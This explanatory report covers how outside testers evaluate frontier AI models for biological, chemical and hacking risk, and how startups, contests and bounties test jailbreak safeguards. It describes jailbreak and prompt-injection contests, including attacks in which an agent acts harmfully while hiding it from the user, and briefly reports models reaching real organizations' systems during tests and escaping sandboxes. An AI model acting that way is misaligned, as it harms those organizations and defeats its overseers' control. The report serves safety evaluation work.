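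All of these results were produced on a computer, and nobody ordered the DNA or tried to recover the original sequence in a laboratory. Anthropic's doubt about whether high-scoring designs would work biologically applies to each of them. Real screening companies may also use software that the testers do not have. Liu and colleagues still recommend that developers block this ability for everyone, while giving accredited researchers more access to the other two.

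### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site ran a trial of hands-on laboratory work with 153 participants in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier public trials of this kind had ten participants or fewer, or were short. One of the paper's senior authors works at METR.

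The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models in the trial, and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. They advised on the design but had no authority over it. In *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Forum promised that an independent board of biosafety and security experts would review the results before publication. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the board. The Forum also supported the development of the VCT and B3 through its AI Safety Fund, according to the same post.

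The participants had almost no laboratory experience, though half were from biology-related fields. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. All of them had four hours of training in how to use a language model, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them, and an inventory that included things they did not need.

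The five tasks ranged from using a pipette accurately to producing a harmless virus, and together they resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks. Four participants with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The people judging the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

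Some of the other results favored the models. In cell culture, 69% of those with models succeeded against 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success, had no effect or helped quite a bit, but they probably did not triple it.

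The main comparison was weak because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to do so. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed an effect that large.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily notice these errors. Over the eight weeks, the model users lost confidence in the models' helpfulness, while the internet group became more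 convinced that a model would have helped them.

These results apply to the models of mid-2025. Participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end of the study. Agents have since become very good at tasks like Fragment Design, which involve some of the same sequence work that the 2025 models got wrong. People are also gaining experience with these tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with extra tools built around them.

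Later models' higher test scores do not prove that they would help, either. The participants had o3, which outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT, yet it made little visible difference to whether they finished. They also did not have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. The only good way to find out whether the models of 2026 help is to repeat the trial with them, preferably with more people, including some who already have laboratory skills. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models.

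### Do the tests measure weapons risk?

Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, had asked for trials of this kind in June 2025. They reviewed the biological tests of eight developers and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

Their first argument was that the public question sets developers relied on heavily had become saturated. These sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had gone from scoring below experts in early 2023 to near-perfect scores on most of them. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, because a model that cannot answer the questions could hardly guide a novice. A high score is ambiguous, since the test leaves out most of what makes the real task hard, so the test loses most of its value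 once every new model scores high.

Ho and Berg also complained that they could not tell what many of the other tests measured. In one of Anthropic's trials, the threshold for serious concern was five times an internet baseline of 25%, or 125%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Some secrecy is reasonable in this field, but Ho and Berg doubted that it explained omissions like this one.

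Lastly, Ho and Berg argued that on-screen tests measure little of the hands-on skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory that sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism say an attacker would need. They thought the sceptics might overstate the importance of hands-on skill. They also agreed with Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule the danger out.

They considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative of the common question sets, and at the time it was not saturated. The best models still get around 40% of the questions wrong, so in that sense it remains unsaturated. But they now outscore every virologist who took the test, so a further gain of five points cannot be matched to a level of human skill.

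The testers concede most of this. Cai said that many biology tests were "pretty much saturated" and that the VCT only covers single questions and answers, which is why SecureBio moved on to agents and laboratory checks. The nonprofit also publishes a dashboard with more than three years of its scores, all produced with the same settings. At the dashboard's launch, SecureBio said this was partly so that people can see when a test stops being useful. Mueller and Donoughe called the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question and made it a priority for 2026.

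SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* also argues for continuing to measure despite this uncertainty. A model that can hack acts directly on computers, so its danger becomes obvious fairly suddenly. Biological help has to pass through a person in a laboratory, so SecureBio expects the danger to grow gradually, without a clear threshold. Governments would then need to watch a trend, and SecureBio offers its Bio Capabilities Index for this purpose, which combines several tests into a single score.

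An index that links old tests to new ones is a good answer to the complaint about saturation, because it lets testers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones. It does little about the other problem, because it still averages only on-screen tests. The novice trial remains the best public evidence on how such tests relate to real-world performance, and it found a large gap.

There has been some progress on secrecy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, and it includes sample text. One sample describes the attacker as a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, then explains what a virology test can and cannot show about that group. A developer can publish this much detail without revealing any dangerous questions.

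### Chemical testing

Far less has been published about testing for chemical weapons risks. The main public test is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP-Chem), which has 408 multiple-choice questions. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover general knowledge, synthesis, procurement and similar topics but leave out the most sensitive material.

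In Reflection AI's comparison, the 13 open models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 highest and Beam at 62.4%. The comparison has no human baseline, so it does not show whether a chemist would score above or below 78%. Reflection AI took whichever of the four answer letters the model assigned the highest probability. The models therefore could not reason before answering, which may have lowered their scores.

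WMDP-Chem is also a weaker test than the VCT in other ways. Its questions are public, so they can end up in training data. Ho and Berg thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, perhaps because WMDP's creators wanted it partly for research on making models forget hazardous knowledge. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) objects more generally that a real attacker faces open-ended problems, with no list of options to choose from.

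The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers biology with four question sets, two agent tasks, a refusal test and a trial with people. It covers chemistry with WMDP-Chem and a reference to an outside assessment. Reflection AI concludes from these two sources that Beam's chemical risk is limited. Larger developers have shown a similar imbalance. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2025 review, notes that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 concentrated on biological risks.

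The priority given to biology is understandable, since pathogens, unlike chemicals, can spread from person to person. But it means outsiders know very little about how much models would help with a chemical attack. None of these reports describes a chemical equivalent of ABC-Bench or the novice trial. Apart from WMDP-Chem, the evidence is mostly expert opinion. For example, three chemists examined Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic and disagreed about whether it was useful.

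## 2023–2026: jailbreak testing by startups, contests and bounties

A model's score on a chemistry test does not show how much of that chemistry a malicious user could get out of it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the WMDP-Chem test, on which GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both scored between 70% and 75%. The researchers, who work at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and o1 with less than 15%.

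Unlike a capability evaluation, a safeguard test needs every protection in place exactly as customers will encounter it, and the result may no longer hold after the developer changes a filter. One successful jailbreak also proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, whereas one correct answer to a hard multiple-choice question may be a guess.

Bowen and colleagues want developers to publish both kinds of result. A very capable model with good safeguards is still seriously dangerous if someone bypasses them, and a weak model may look safe only because it has little harmful information to reveal.

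### Measuring a safeguard

Testers most often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, which depends heavily on what they count as an attempt. In the spring of 2025, the Pittsburgh startup Gray Swan ran a public contest to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. By that count 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the paper gives an average success rate of 12.7%. It defines the rate per user session instead of per attempt, which probably explains most of the difference.

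The number of tries matters even more. The organizers ran the best attacks from the contest on 19 models. The attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviors when given one try at each, and for most models that rose to nearly all of them with ten tries. The 8.5% that Gray Swan reported for GPT-6 Astra was measured with up to 15 attempts per scenario. If every attempt had the same chance of success, each would work about 0.6% of the time.

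Some testers instead measure how long a skilled person takes to find a first successful jailbreak. The FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* put this at about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms on the same model. Times are easier to relate to a real attacker than percentages, but a different team might have taken far less or far more time.

A universal jailbreak, one method that works across many requests, is much more useful to an attacker than a one-off success. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its test questions, but only $10,000 for getting them with several prompts.

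Definitions of "universal" vary. Anthropic has required detailed answers to all ten queries on a list, while OpenAI later cut its own list to five. FAR.AI counts a method as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Two developers who both report that nobody found a universal jailbreak may therefore have set quite different tests.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts on four models and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and thought that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

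These figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what an attack would cost, because they are based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The ranking is still worrying, because an attacker who fails to jailbreak Fable 5 can try Grok instead. Excellent safeguards at two companies do not help much if a third sells a similarly capable model that is cheap to jailbreak.

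### Hired teams

Developers choose a hired team and usually pay for its time, whether or not it finds any faults. Haize Labs, which Leonard Tang co-founded in 2024, tested GPT-4o for OpenAI on these terms and also had Anthropic as a customer, according to Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*. Tang wanted a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". A firm paid by the companies it tests cannot fully meet that standard, though it can still find faults.

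The main advantage for the developer is time to fix problems. One GPT-4o tester told Sherwood News about testing five or six versions of the model in three months. Most of the testers who spoke to the outlet thought OpenAI had listened and made changes.

FAR.AI's work on GPT-5 is probably the best public example of what a small team can add. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns for the model totaled more than 9,000 hours. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI found the new safeguards stronger than those of o3 but still bypassed all the real-time ones. OpenAI closed the gap before release, and FAR.AI postponed publishing the details to give OpenAI time to strengthen its protections further. FAR.AI also found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and worked with Anthropic on them.

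In a much narrower engagement, 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get Claude Opus 4.8 to produce ransomware while it ran behind Fable 5's safeguards, and failed, according to SC Media. Anthropic explains that Fable 5 passes requests its filters identify as hacking to Opus 4.8. Twenty hours is short for this kind of work, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

Developers also cannot count on these firms staying available. Beacon Software, a Toronto company that owns 45 software businesses, bought Haize Labs in September 2026, as Dina reported in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (2026). Haize's team is becoming Beacon's research group and will work on AI for customers such as campgrounds and construction companies. Gryphon's staff, by contrast, kept testing models after Deloitte bought the firm.

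### Open contests

Anyone can enter the public contests on Arena, a website that Gray Swan opened in September 2024. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that entrants in the first contest broke some Chinese open models within minutes. He said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but that clever entrants could usually break them within about a day.

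The spring 2025 contest was much larger, with almost 2,000 participants, 22 models and $171,800 in prizes. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They earned money for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model. AI judges ruled on the attempts, and experts from government institutes handled appeals. Participants eventually got every model to commit every type of violation.

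Gray Swan ran another contest in late 2025, limited to prompt injections. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 worked. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would usually succeed less often per attempt, because the entrants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing an attack.

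Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and entrants were still finding successful attacks when the contest ended. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models, and the UK and US government institutes received all the attacks. Developers also learned how they compared with their competitors, which they seldom learn from a private test.

Attacks that succeeded against well-defended models were the most useful. The organizers re-ran 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, and these worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models in the contest. None of the re-run attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A developer with strong safeguards therefore gains little from thousands of successful attacks on weakly defended models.

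Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The new contest, also on prompt injection, was to release fresh scenarios every week until November 2. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the contest targets production versions of agents, including the software that customers use around the model. Entrants must supervise the agent under attack, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

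The prize money is 7.5 times that of the late 2025 contest, perhaps partly because good entrants are harder to find. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking without a lot of effort from the company. The new site has beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in more people.

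### Invitation-only bounties

In a bounty program, the developer pays only for successful attacks, and it usually chooses who may take part when the subject is dangerous. Anthropic has run several with HackerOne, a company that organizes bounties for software flaws. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and let participants attack safeguards it had not yet released. These were filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, that block questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

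Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and VentureBeat reported that none of them found a universal jailbreak. At the $100 an hour that most GPT-4 testers earned, those hours would have cost more than $300,000. Bounties are cheap for developers partly because participants risk finding nothing and going unpaid.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public for a week in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline universal one. The public participants did better than the invited experts, but they attacked a different version and faced eight questions instead of ten.

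Later rewards have been higher. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount in April. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The program tests whether a capable outsider can defeat one particular set of biosafety questions, but OpenAI does not have to publish the result.

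*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the existing programs too narrow. OpenAI's separate bounty for agents that cause harm had rewarded only six reports, and recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The post gives good safeguards as the most likely reason, but notes that outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI does not publish what it accepts and rejects. That program also asks for attacks that work at least half the time, which makes reports easier to verify, but an attacker may need to succeed only once.

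### What 300 failures prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and all fail. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. With *p* at 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

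Even a 1% success rate would be enough for a patient attacker, who would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

The calculation also assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones. But an adaptive attacker studies why an attempt failed and tries something else, and the failure of old methods doesn't limit how well a new one works. Once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, the success rate for everyone who has it may jump from nearly zero to nearly 100%. The attempts in the test may also not have been independent, since 300 variations on one idea are closer to one attempt than to 300.

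There is good evidence that defences can pass initial tests and still be broken later. Dziemian and colleagues point to adaptive attacks that easily beat defences previously reported to have a 0% attack success rate. Anthropic's classifiers had survived 3,000 hours of expert attack before the public contest produced a universal jailbreak in a week. Anthropic has since tested a newer version with 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, and its red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This result is impressive, but it mainly covers the methods the red teamers thought of.

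Fable 5 went through similar tests before its launch in June 2026. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks, which by the same arithmetic puts the success rate below about 0.15%. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked only on a specific, fairly simple task. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Developers could avoid some of these disputes by publishing in advance what counts as a jailbreak.

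### Crowds or hired experts

Crowds include people no developer would think of hiring, such as the Melbourne lawyer who was the top performer on the original Arena. Crowds are also cheap. Prize money in both of Gray Swan's 2025 contests came to about $86 per participant, less than most GPT-4 testers earned in an hour, not counting the cost of building the contests and running the models. The organizers also published detailed results for named models, which hired teams can seldom do.

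But most participants contribute little. In the late 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across many scenarios and models with only small changes. Four people each accounted for a whole family. So although a contest may look expensive, it is partly an efficient way to find a few experts. Prizes based on the number of successes may also encourage people to repeat an easy attack when the developer would learn more from a new one.

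Public contests are a poor fit for the most dangerous subjects. Organizers cannot give strangers a model without safeguards or publish sensitive questions about pathogens, and a talented amateur may not know whether a biological answer is correct. The case for contests is strongest for prompt injection, because the harm is simulated and software can often check whether the agent took the forbidden action. To test for weapons risks, developers need vetted people, probably in several groups working separately, since a single group may share the developer's blind spots.

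Gray Swan uses its contests to recruit for this more sensitive work. It invites top performers to paid testing engagements and runs private arenas for developers, where vetted participants under non-disclosure agreements sometimes attack models that have no safeguards.

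## 2024–2026: offensive-security firms and tests of hacking ability

In a hacking test, the model attacks a target that the tester provides, whereas in a jailbreak test people attack the model. Building a realistic target requires knowing how to break into computer systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone to the same company for that expertise.

### From Pattern Labs to Irregular

Irregular was called Pattern Labs until 2025. The earliest dated entry on its *Publications* page is a May 2024 conference talk by Yoni Rozenshein about getting language models to play capture-the-flag. In October 2024, the company published a list of the hacking skills worth testing and three articles on how to design evaluations. It had noticed that researchers wrote a lot about testing models but little about whether the tests were any good.

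In 2025 Irregular evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (April), two Claude 4 models (July), GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) and GPT-5.2-Codex (December). It also wrote a paper with Anthropic on protecting model weights and users' data, so it was helping to secure a developer whose models it tested.

Irregular helped Anthropic build 23 private capture-the-flag challenges for Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of eight developers' models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 included an outside assessment by the same company, under the name Pattern Labs. The comparison does not mention Irregular working with any other developer. Google DeepMind used its own exercises and existing challenges, xAI used public benchmarks, and the three Chinese developers did not mention any hacking tests.

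Other security firms do related work, but the public evidence for it is much thinner. SpecterOps, whose staff attack clients' networks to find weaknesses, sells large simulated networks for testing models. The company says on its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, that leading AI developers and government evaluators trust these networks, but it gives no results for named models. 10a Labs tested a Claude model's safeguards by trying to get it to produce ransomware. XBOW builds an automated hacking product and says that it reached first place on HackerOne's leaderboard using a recent frontier model. That ranking reflects XBOW's software and the model together. Anthropic also worked with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines.

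### How testers build a hacking test

*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, by Yan, explains that the basic parts of a hacking test are a vulnerable system, some information for the model, a set of tools and a way to grade the result. The system can be one program or a simulated network of office computers, usually called a cyber range. Testers try to isolate the system from everything else. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra without public internet access. That precaution looked more important after Claude models got into three organizations' real systems during tests in third-party environments, which Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

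The tester then decides how much to tell the model. In the hardest version, the model gets only the program's code and must find a flaw by itself, much like looking for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. In easier versions, the tester adds a description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it or an input that makes the program crash. Two tests of the same program can therefore measure different abilities.

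Most tests also give the model a command line, a code editor and ordinary security tools. Some add web search or a way to keep notes during long tasks. A real attacker would supply such tools too.

Before using a challenge, the tester should check that somebody can solve it, because otherwise a score of zero might only mean that the tester misconfigured a server. The UK AI Security Institute built this check into Inspect Cyber, its free software for writing hacking tests.

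Hacking tests are easier to grade than biology tests because the result is usually unambiguous. Software only has to check whether the model has retrieved the hidden string. But a model may find the string by a shortcut, so ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 known flaws, uses a second AI agent to confirm that the model exploited the intended flaw. Some tests also give partial credit. ExploitBench, another public benchmark, has 16 markers of progress between reaching the faulty code and taking full control of the program.

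The tester also has to decide how hard each challenge is. Irregular does this before any model tries it, with a scoring system named SOLVE. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the system to long operations and relates the scores to human skill:

| Score | Who could solve it |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3.9 (easy) | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0 to 6.9 (medium) | An experienced researcher |
| 7.0 to 8.9 (hard) | An expert |
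| 9.0 to 10 (expert) | Someone with top research skills |

For long operations, Irregular scores the skills needed at each step and combines the scores. If a step needs two skills with scores *a* and *b*, the step's score is ln(e^*a* + e^*b* − 1). Each extra point represents about 2.7 times as much difficulty, so the harder skill has the most effect on the result. A step that needs exploit-writing at 3.0 and stealth at 1.9 scores 3.2, and a step that needs two skills at 3.0 scores 3.7.

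Irregular combines the steps in the same way, then adds up to two points for the difficulty of planning and coordinating the whole operation. Its worked example is a ten-step imitation of a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scores only 3.4, a level a newcomer could manage, but the whole operation scores 5.4. The added points account for planning and coordination, which single-task tests miss. Irregular admits that the scale is subjective and has colleagues review the scores before using them.

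### Ten percent or 72 percent

Scores based on different numbers of attempts cannot be compared. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent try, the chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so it has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. One tester could correctly report 10% and another 72% for the same model on the same challenge.

Nobody can use this formula to convert one kind of score into the other, either, because the challenges in a real test vary in difficulty. On SRE-Bench, which measures how well models work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the challenges on the first try and 68.7% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If all the challenges had been equally hard for Sol, four independent tries would have raised its score to about 96%. Sol evidently solved some of them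 reliably and kept failing at others. In the extreme case, a model that averages 10% always solves the same tenth of the challenges and never solves the rest, so giving it 12 tries doesn't raise its score.

Computing budgets have to match too. For the AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, researchers ran seven models on two cyber ranges with different computing budgets. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in each run, so each tenfold increase produced roughly the same gain, with no sign of a plateau. A model's score therefore depends partly on how much computing power the tester allows.

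Cost may matter more to an attacker than the success rate. Irregular calculates an expected cost per success, which is roughly the cost of one try divided by the chance that it works. If a try costs $20 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs about $200 on average. A criminal might consider that a good price, even though a 10% success rate may look reassuring in a system card. The calculation assumes that failed tries are harmless to the attacker, but on a well-monitored network the first few failures might alert the defenders and end the attack.

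### Irregular's three suites

The Atomic Challenges are the simplest. Each is a self-contained problem in network attack simulation, finding and exploiting flaws, or evasion. Pattern Labs' assessment of GPT-5 already covered the same three areas. These challenges show which skills a model has, but not whether it can combine them.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company turns real attacks into tests of hacking ability. Irregular studies an attack, extracts the decisions the attackers faced and arranges them in an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each one requires. It then builds a new simulated organization where a similar attack is possible. The organization may have an internal wiki, old misconfigured machines, monitoring tools that respond to the intruder and simulated employees who vary in how easily they can be fooled.

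A model can be good at every separate task and still fail here because it loses track of which machines it has reached, or continues with a plan that no longer makes sense. Irregular records these failures as well as the final result. It is especially interested in whether a model could guide someone with little skill through an entire attack, which would matter more than saving an expert a few hours.

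FrontierCyber tests models on real systems, such as phones, routers, databases and browsers, many of them fully up to date. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, nobody plants a flaw, and Irregular specifies only the system, the objective and the starting position, so the model has to find its own way in. Some challenges use older software with a known flaw, and Irregular labels those separately because exploiting a known flaw is a different skill from finding a new one.

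Because the challenges are realistic, nobody knows in advance how to solve many of them, or whether a solution exists. Irregular estimates their difficulty from factors such as the complexity of the code and how thoroughly other researchers have examined it, then sorts them into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. A model may fail an Elite challenge because it lacks the skill or because the system has no exploitable flaw.

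The scores also go out of date. Once a manufacturer learns of a flaw, it issues a patch and the details may become public, so a later model faces a different problem. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same snapshot of the suite, run at the same time, and says results should be dated. It used the same snapshot for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but its published results do not give the date of each test.

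### Scores from 2025 to GPT-6 Astra

The early public record has few numbers. Irregular used 48 challenges for the Claude 4 models and Anthropic used 23 for Sonnet 4.5, but these were different sets, so readers cannot infer a trend from them.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models scored close to zero on its hardest Atomic tasks until the middle of 2025, then reached roughly 60% by late fall. Irregular attributes this jump partly to better software around the models. Scores on Cybench, a public set of tasks from hacking competitions, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

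Long operations were still too hard for models. In November 2025, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that no model the company had tested could solve any of its scenarios. The next month, Irregular wrote that models were good at individual moves but bad at strategy, and warned against relying on this weakness to last. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nine of ten scenarios at least once.

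Irregular published its results for that model in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. OpenAI added some details in its system card:

| Suite | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | All 226 challenges | 34 (15%) | 86 (38%) |
| | Easy | 14% | 63% |
| | Medium | 15% | 30% |
| | Hard | 17% | 39% |
| | Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
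| CyScenarioBench | Average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| | Solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Atomic Challenges | Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| | Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| | Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, which had launched only about two months earlier. It also found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including flaws in a widely used database and an up-to-date phone. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. OpenAI also found a large improvement in its internal tests, where Sol solved one of 22 private challenges modeled on OpenAI's own systems and Astra solved ten.

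The difficulty ratings did much worse. Astra solved more of the Hard challenges than the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. Irregular warns that its estimate for any one challenge may be wrong and that readers should look at the whole suite, but the results are odd even across the whole suite. Perhaps what makes a system hard for people matters little to a model, or perhaps the ratings are inaccurate. Either way, it is not very informative to say that a model has reached the "Hard" level. The total of 86 against 34 is more reliable because it does not depend on the ratings.

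Astra scored much higher than Sol at breaking in but no higher at evading detection. If that result holds outside the test, it is good news mainly for organizations that watch their networks closely, which many do not.

### From a score to a real attack

Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). It later decided that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model.

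No percentage on Irregular's tests corresponds to this definition, so somebody has to judge whether a model meets it. Irregular concluded that people could use Astra to attack real systems and that the risk was meaningful, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of its browser tests, for instance, ran with the browser's main protective barrier off. On this evidence alone, a cautious reader might have put Astra just below Critical.

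OpenAI had other evidence. On August 7, almost four weeks before it released the model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level. In experiments described in the system card, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

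OpenAI saw successes against hardened targets and Irregular did not, but these findings do not necessarily conflict. The targets differed, and OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents at its highest reasoning setting. Performance depends strongly on budget, and Irregular has not published the time or computing budget for its challenges. OpenAI's higher result is the better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

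Even realistic test suites omit parts of a real attack. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* excludes hiring human helpers and buying from criminal markets, which might let an attacker skip the hardest step. SOLVE+ leaves out anything that requires being physically near the target. Tests also seldom include defenders as attentive as those at a large bank, who could make an attack harder.

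### Models released since

Newer models appear to be better still. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 both came out in November 2026. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

The AI Security Institute, a government tester, used a simulated company network named Zero Energy for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network's builders had designed it to have no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

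If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs imply with 95% confidence that the success rate on this network is above about 78%. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, a price at which the success rate would matter little to an attacker.

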